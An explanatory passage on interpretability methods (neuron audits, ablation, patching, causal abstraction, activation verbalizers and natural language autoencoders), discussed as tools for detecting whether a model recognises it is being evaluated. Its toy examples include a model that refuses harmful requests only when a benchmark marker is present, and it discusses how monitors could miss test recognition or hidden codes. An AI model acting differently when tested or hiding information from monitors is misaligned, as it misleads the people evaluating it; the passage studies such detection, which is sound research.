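These doubts are partly about whether an SAE's features are real units of the model. That question doesn't arise for neurons, which are the individual units in the part of a transformer layer called the MLP. The toy network's layer had a single neuron, which read from the stream and wrote back to it. Researchers can find neurons without training a second network. Neurons also aren't arbitrary coordinates, because the step that turns negative values into zero acts on each one separately, so rotating a layer's neurons would change what the network computes. For neurons, the question is whether a short description can capture what they do.

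In 2023 most individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from that year. When Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer model were, on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

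A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron that became positive for cat faces and negative for the fronts of cars would count as one polysemantic neuron or as two poles with one job each. Cammarata also allows a job to have small related offshoots. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata presents it as a rough guide and says it depends on how many weak activations one includes.

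Some of the change since 2023 comes from better ways of interpreting neurons. The Titanic neuron was often active because the next word was going to be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated functions. Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover, and found no later neuron that recovered it.

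Changes to the network itself can also make its neurons easier to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. So the original layer really was harder to interpret, but not because it had too few neurons, which is the explanation superposition would suggest.

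*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the activating text, and the neuron's automated description didn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

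That figure depends on another method, the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens averages the effect of small changes in a model's activations over many positions in text to estimate which concepts the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that very noisy values at some positions corrupt this average. The J-lens may also miss contributions that don't correspond to any word.

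A neuron with a clear output can still be a poor guide to what the model has recognised. Activity in the "John" neuron doesn't show which John the text is about. A neuron that promoted the word "test" for exams, blood samples and software would also have a clear output, but it would be useless for detecting evaluation awareness. The studies from 2023 and 2026 partly disagree because they differ in whether they measured what a neuron responds to or what it contributes to the output.

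### How many neurons does it take?

A model may also use so many neurons at once that describing each one isn't enough. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity across ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted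 with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and a passage about the Titanic is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about another shipwreck. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three families of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

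In models with a router, the router may explain some of the neurons' apparent cleanness. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will be active mostly on legal text, whatever they detect. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router with a standard clustering method that sorted the same tokens into groups, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Their post also doesn't include a test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

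The 1.7% and 90% figures come from studies that used different models, labelling methods and definitions of a readable neuron, so we can't tell from them how much each change contributed to the gap. Researchers could find out by applying the current methods to the 2023 language models. The Titanic and "John" examples already make it likely that the earlier studies underestimated how readable neurons are. These examples don't rule out superposition, and SAE features may still be useful even if neurons are readable.

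Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons they selected mostly detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

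Safety evaluators also need descriptions that hold in unusual situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems nobody has yet observed. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most. Unexplained neurons also make it hard to prove that a model did not recognise a test. Cammarata's audits left 2–4% of poles unexplained. If the same share of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for each token were unexplained, that would be about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons per token.

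## Do interventions single out the mechanism a model runs?

Even if we knew what every neuron in a model responds to, we might not know which neurons produce a given behaviour. Researchers use interventions to find out.

As a small test case, suppose Model B, which refuses harmful requests only when they carry a benchmark marker, has three units. Unit m is 1 if the prompt has the marker, h is 1 if the request is harmful, and q is 1 if the prompt is a question. Each is 0 otherwise. The model computes a refusal score of m + h − 1.5 and refuses if the score is above zero.

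Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. A harmful question with the marker scores 0.5, so the model refuses. If a researcher sets m to zero, the score falls to −0.5 and the model answers. Setting q to zero makes no difference.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Unlike setting the activation to zero, this inserts a value that the model produces itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation from that run and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

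A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when researchers remove everything else. In Model B, m and h are enough. With three units, a researcher can try all eight subsets. Large models have far too many subsets to try them all, so circuit-discovery methods usually ablate or patch components one at a time and keep those that have an effect.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

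Finding a circuit tells researchers where a computation happens, but they still have to work out what the circuit computes. They can use causal abstraction to test a proposed algorithm. They match each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network, make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

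A natural algorithm for Model B has two variables, M (the prompt has the marker) and H (the request is harmful), and refuses if both are true. We match M to m and H to h, then copy m from one prompt, the source, into a run on another, the base:

| Run | m | h | Score | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: harmful, no marker | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Answers | Answers |
| Source: harmless, with marker | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Answers | Answers |
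| Base, with m from the source | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses |

This swap is called an interchange intervention. The algorithm correctly predicts a refusal that neither prompt produces on its own. If we had matched M to q and both prompts were questions, copying q would have changed nothing, and the prediction would have failed.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true over n pairs of prompts:

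IIA = (1/n) Σ [Net(bᵢ, m ← m(sᵢ)) = Alg(bᵢ, M ← M(sᵢ))]

Net and Alg are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, and bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source in pair i. The arrow means "replace with", and the square bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If 90 of 100 swaps match, the IIA is 90%.

In a real network, a variable like M may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates, then swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this map to make swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Because the map is trained for high IIA, researchers have to measure IIA on new examples. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter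 definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate part of the network for each variable.

### Two pathways, each enough by itself

Causal tests can fail to distinguish between explanations even in a tiny network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example, adapted here to evaluation awareness. Suppose a model has two units, t₁ and t₂, that both equal 1 when the prompt is a test and 0 otherwise. The model refuses if either unit is 1.

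If a researcher ablates t₁, the model still refuses every test, because t₂ is still 1. Ablating only t₂ changes nothing either. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit matters.

Now the researcher checks which circuits are sufficient. Unit t₁ reproduces every response with t₂ removed, and t₂ does the same with t₁ removed. So three circuits make no errors: t₁ alone, t₂ alone, and both together. Only the circuit with neither unit fails, and if a quarter of the prompts are tests, it is wrong a quarter of the time.

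Removing both units at once would show that they matter. But a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to try, and the backup may involve more than two components. Real models do compensate for ablations, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists this "self-repair" among the reasons causal interventions don't give clean information. So if researchers ablate a direction for evaluation awareness and the model behaves as before, its behaviour may still have depended on recognising the test.

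An interchange intervention distinguishes between these explanations. If the researcher sets t₁ to 1 on an ordinary prompt, the model refuses. This rules out "t₂ alone", which predicts no change. Setting t₂ to 1 rules out "t₁ alone" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. This worked because we knew where to intervene. In a large network, a second pathway might operate only on certain prompts, and researchers wouldn't know in advance which swaps would expose it.

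### How many explanations fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that pass standard tests in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could look separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

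Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. So perfect IIA did not determine which algorithm the network ran, or where.

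When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts partly exaggerate the disagreement. The two-pathway model would add three circuits to such a count, although they differ only in how much of the redundancy they include. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model performs far more tasks but is also far larger, and nobody has shown whether the number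 of tasks or the model's size has the stronger effect at that scale.

### A swap that uses a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the signal passes through the third.

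To patch along a direction v of length one, researchers change only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v

With inputs of 1 for the base and 5 for the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v be (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units. Patching along v changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch doesn't change that unit. It uses the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

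Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability to attention heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that copy the other one. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

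Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the preference is gone on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
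|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the MLP, the next step is its own output weights, and for the residual stream, it is the three main heads that copy the name. Replacing one direction in the MLP's activation had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that the output weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such an effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

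Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that removing the ignored part as a test would also rule out the third unit in the toy network, even though everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal. Raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third unit's direction also has a part that the output ignores. Without this part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

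Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The two groups largely agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they measured an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

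Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The −8% for the whole MLP and the result with random weights are harder to dismiss. Two parts of the MLP could still carry the order of the names and cancel each other out, so that a patch has an effect only if it changes just one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it unlikely.

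As a remedy, they recommend restricting the map to the residual stream, because every earlier component adds its output for a token to that token's stream. No component can then carry the information around the patch, whereas the residual stream does so when researchers patch an MLP. The transformer's design justifies this restriction without a theory of how models represent concepts.

### Maps that do the work themselves

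Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task if the alignment map can be arbitrarily flexible. Two of the assumptions are that, at each layer, every input produces a different activation and every possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can itself identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and choose an activation that gives the required output.

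They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of sentence about two names. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order the second time and answers accordingly. With a flexible map, the IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes a network that performs the task, so the problem also occurs in models the theorem doesn't cover.

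The theorem no longer applies if the map is restricted to linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. But the restriction is justified only if the network represents the relevant variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that a linear map can miss a real mechanism, while a flexible one can make a mechanism appear to exist when it doesn't. Probes involve the same trade-off.

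Testing on new names also prevents the result. Sutter and colleagues found low IIA when they trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another. This restriction is easier to justify, since a mechanism for choosing between two names should work whatever the names are. An untrained copy of the network can also serve as a null, as it does for probes.

Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imagines adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swaps then make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". The paper reports finding such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit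 addition. The direction that changes the output here is one the model normally uses, unlike the silent unit in the earlier toy network.

The same mistake could produce false evidence that a model acts on evaluation awareness. Suppose unit g is 1 for tests and −1 for real use but affects nothing, and the model refuses when another unit, r, is above zero. Take two harmless prompts, one a test and one real, with r at −0.5 for both. If we patch activations from the test prompt into the real one along the direction halfway between g and r, both units rise by 1. This raises r to 0.5 and the model refuses, which makes it look as if recognising a test caused the refusal.

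In this example, the unedited runs would reveal the error, because the model answers the test prompt too. They might not reveal it if every test prompt in the sample were a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway. Researchers would then need harmless test prompts, or evidence from the weights that g influences r.

### Is there one mechanism to find?

Mechanistic realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, so when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the evidence is incomplete. Their best argument is that choosing the wrong explanation can lead to practical mistakes. Suppose that in the two-pathway model, t₁ responds to benchmark headers and t₂ to multiple-choice questions, and every test so far has had both. An evaluator who accepts "t₁ alone" and monitors only t₁ will not notice when the model recognizes a multiple-choice test that has no header.

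Realists also have to say when a network counts as running an algorithm. Philosophers have long worried that, if we can map physical states to computational ones however we like, nearly every system runs nearly every computation. Geiger and colleagues answer that the map must preserve the effects of interventions. The theorem about flexible maps shows that we must also restrict which maps we allow.

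Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much depends on the choice of variables. One circuit checks whether each of two pairs of digits matches, then checks whether the two results agree. A reversible relabelling turns it into a circuit that has no variable for whether the second pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four digits. A realist needs a reason to prefer one set of variables to the other. In a transformer, the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs may provide one, since these components often do different jobs.

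Realists can accept more than one correct description, though. As Geiger and colleagues note, the same program can be correctly described as gradient descent, as Adam (a type of gradient descent), or as Adam with a given learning rate. Two explanations conflict only if they disagree at the same level of detail.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that no explanation is correct independently of a purpose, but that once researchers choose their questions and the kinds of explanation they will accept, the network determines which explanation is best. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. For the two-pathway model before the swaps, they would report that either pathway is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which one the model uses.

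Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges explanations by whether they help to solve problems, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and says it would have made faster progress by testing them on tasks instead of improving measures such as reconstruction error. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Tasks can also test understanding, as when researchers use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team doesn't dismiss full reverse-engineering, but would judge it by practical results too.

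The main objection is that an intervention can succeed without revealing how the unedited model works. One method edits a model's weights to change a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The edit may be enough for someone who only wants the model to answer "Rome", but it doesn't show where the model had stored "Paris". Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated has the same limit, and Google DeepMind's team says that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty.

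Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists routinely do and probably can't avoid doing. Makelov and colleagues argue similarly when they doubt that the MLP contains two signals that cancel. Their analysis suggests that DAS could find a misleading direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs carried signals that cancelled so exactly.

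But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who ask why one extra node should be enough to reject a completely different account. In the two-pathway model, preferring fewer parts eliminates the right answer, the circuit with both units, and leaves t₁ and t₂ tied. Because the two units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

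## When a language model puts activations into words, whose knowledge is it reporting?

Probes and interventions produce scores or changes in behaviour, which a person then has to put into words. An activation verbalizer is a model that writes a description of an activation from another model, called the target. An evaluator could run one during a safety test and read "the model suspects a test". But the verbalizer has also learned about safety tests and most other things people write about, so even a correct description may come from that learning rather than from anything the target has computed.

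### Reading activations with a second model

The simplest version needs no training. *Patchscopes* (2024) copies one token's activation from the target model and inserts it into a second run, whose prompt asks for a description or is an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is". The second run can use the same model, which already processes activations of this kind.

Ordinary training gives a model no practice at describing activations. LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, adds this practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a language model writes an instruction for the target model, such as to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, along with a question and answer about what the instruction asks for. The verbalizer gets the target's activations and the question, and learns to give the answer. Pan and colleagues call this training Latent Interpretation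 Tuning (LIT).

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. A researcher can ask these oracles any question, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?", and will get an answer whether or not the activation contains the information needed to answer it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

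Oracles also give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that, for free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was the agreement among twenty sampled answers. This helps detect random errors, but an oracle that makes the same mistake every time will still look confident.

### How much can a reader answer without the activations?

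In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers convey anything a researcher couldn't get from the target's inputs and outputs. They used existing benchmarks that cover six kinds of fact. For example, the target reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. They ran the test on two 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

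| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched or beat both verbalizers, so these benchmarks can't show that a verbalizer has found anything beyond the text. They do show that LIT gets information from the activations, because it had no other way to identify the country the question was about. But once it had identified the United States, it could have supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

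Li and colleagues showed that this route is possible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations, a step called text inversion, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary language model. Given every token's activation at one layer, this two-step method averaged 0.64 on Llama, the same as LIT. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion an explicit part of its method, so a user can at least inspect the recovered text before trusting the answer.

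Text inversion could easily produce a false finding of evaluation awareness. Suppose the verbalizer can tell from the activations that the prompt is a chemistry question with four lettered options. It may reasonably infer from the format that "the model is taking an exam" and write that, even though the target never made the connection.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's details fitted common associations with their name, so a verbalizer could guess them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in this version, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details between people. In a third version, the details were made up, including the countries, and neither LIT nor Patchscopes got any answers right, even though the target had learned the facts.

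They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies and reading activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But even those guesses came from the verbalizer, because the target had no training on the made-up facts.

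The scores of zero are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues read activations from the first 15 layers, and the facts may not have been there. On a similar data set with at most ten possible answers, a linear probe trained on labelled activations was right only 18–38% of the time. We shouldn't expect a verbalizer to report facts that a probe can barely find.

*Activation Oracles* provides evidence that verbalizers can also report information that only the target contains. It reports that oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had fine-tuned into a target, even though these didn't appear in the input text and the oracles hadn't been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. If a fact was absent from an oracle's training and can't be inferred from the text, the oracle must have got it from the activations. Li and colleagues tested verbalizers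 with narrower training, which may explain part of the difference in results.

A verbalizer's answer can come from the target, from the text or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to discourage text inversion during training. It gives the oracle activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and asks about the second part. Copying nearby words then doesn't help, but an oracle that recovers the first part could still guess how the reasoning continues.

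### A round trip through English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a verbalizer that needs neither questions nor correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a short English text replaces the list of active features. It works as follows:

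1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record one token's activation, h, from a middle-to-late layer. They scale it to length one.
2. The verbalizer, which has the same architecture as the target, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token. It writes an explanation, z, of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a version of the target cut off after the layer in question, reads only the explanation and produces a new activation, ĥ.
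4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so an NLA that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose a target has only two equally common activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the NLA reconstructs them as (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

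The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the explanation. The verbalizer has no correct explanation to copy, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's open-model NLAs, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This fails if both models start as plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer then writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what it must be "thinking about". They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4,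 and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial style helps keep the text readable.

This objective does not reward explanations for being true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the model thinks a real user is asking" for every activation from a test, and "the model thinks this is a test" for every activation from real use. If the reconstructor had learned the same reversed code, the NLA would reconstruct the activations just as well as it would with the two sentences swapped. Only the warm start and the style penalty tie the words to their usual meanings. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

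Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also argue that an explanation can score well when only part of it is true. In their example, an activation is explained both as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing with little effect on the score. In their terms, reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it is faithful to what the activation does.

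### Starting from false summaries

The warm start teaches the verbalizer what Claude thinks a model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how much the result depends on Claude's summaries. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed the summaries.

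In the first experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second experiment, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The verbalizer has a limited number of tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about any particular one.

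In the third experiment, Claude tried to make every statement in its summaries false. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored how many of the NLA's claims were plausible descriptions of the text.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
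| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible. So training removed a sentence that was useless for reconstruction but left false claims that helped reconstruction, or at least didn't hurt it.

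False claims can help the reconstructor because they still depend on the text. Claude nearly always quoted the final word of a snippet correctly, even when it made up everything else. That word may be most of what the reconstructor needs, because an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which is about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Many of the false statements were also on the right topic. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cooking and another about sport, a reconstructor can learn to tell the topics apart.

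These experiments used a fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and an AI judge. A larger verbalizer might do better. But the experiments show that explanations can be almost entirely false even when FVE is high.

### How often are the explanations right?

NLA explanations are considerably more accurate for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the input text and found that it supported 64% of those about its themes, 28% of those that named a person or thing, and 24% of those about specific details. False claims were usually still related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The Opus NLA's FVE was about 0.61, lower than the Qwen NLA's 0.70, so FVE is a poor guide to an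 NLA's accuracy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of claims. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen explanation gave three other names.

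Not every unsupported claim is false, though. If an explanation correctly stated that a model was planning to write "rabbit", the judge might count this as unsupported, because the word wouldn't be in the text yet. The explanations were also useful despite their errors, since a language model given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

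Lek and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the reconstructor has to output a single guess. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best single guess is no closer than before and the verbalizer is not rewarded. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with similar usefulness overall.

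Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on whether a claim is true, because their results for individual passages were so noisy. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims into false ones in explanations from the released Qwen NLA and found that the reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. The reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but failed when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

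### Hidden codes and agreement with other tools

The reversed code for tests and real use was an invented example, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did look for hidden codes in their NLAs. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. These changes should have destroyed any information the verbalizer had hidden in its exact wording or in the order of the passages. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

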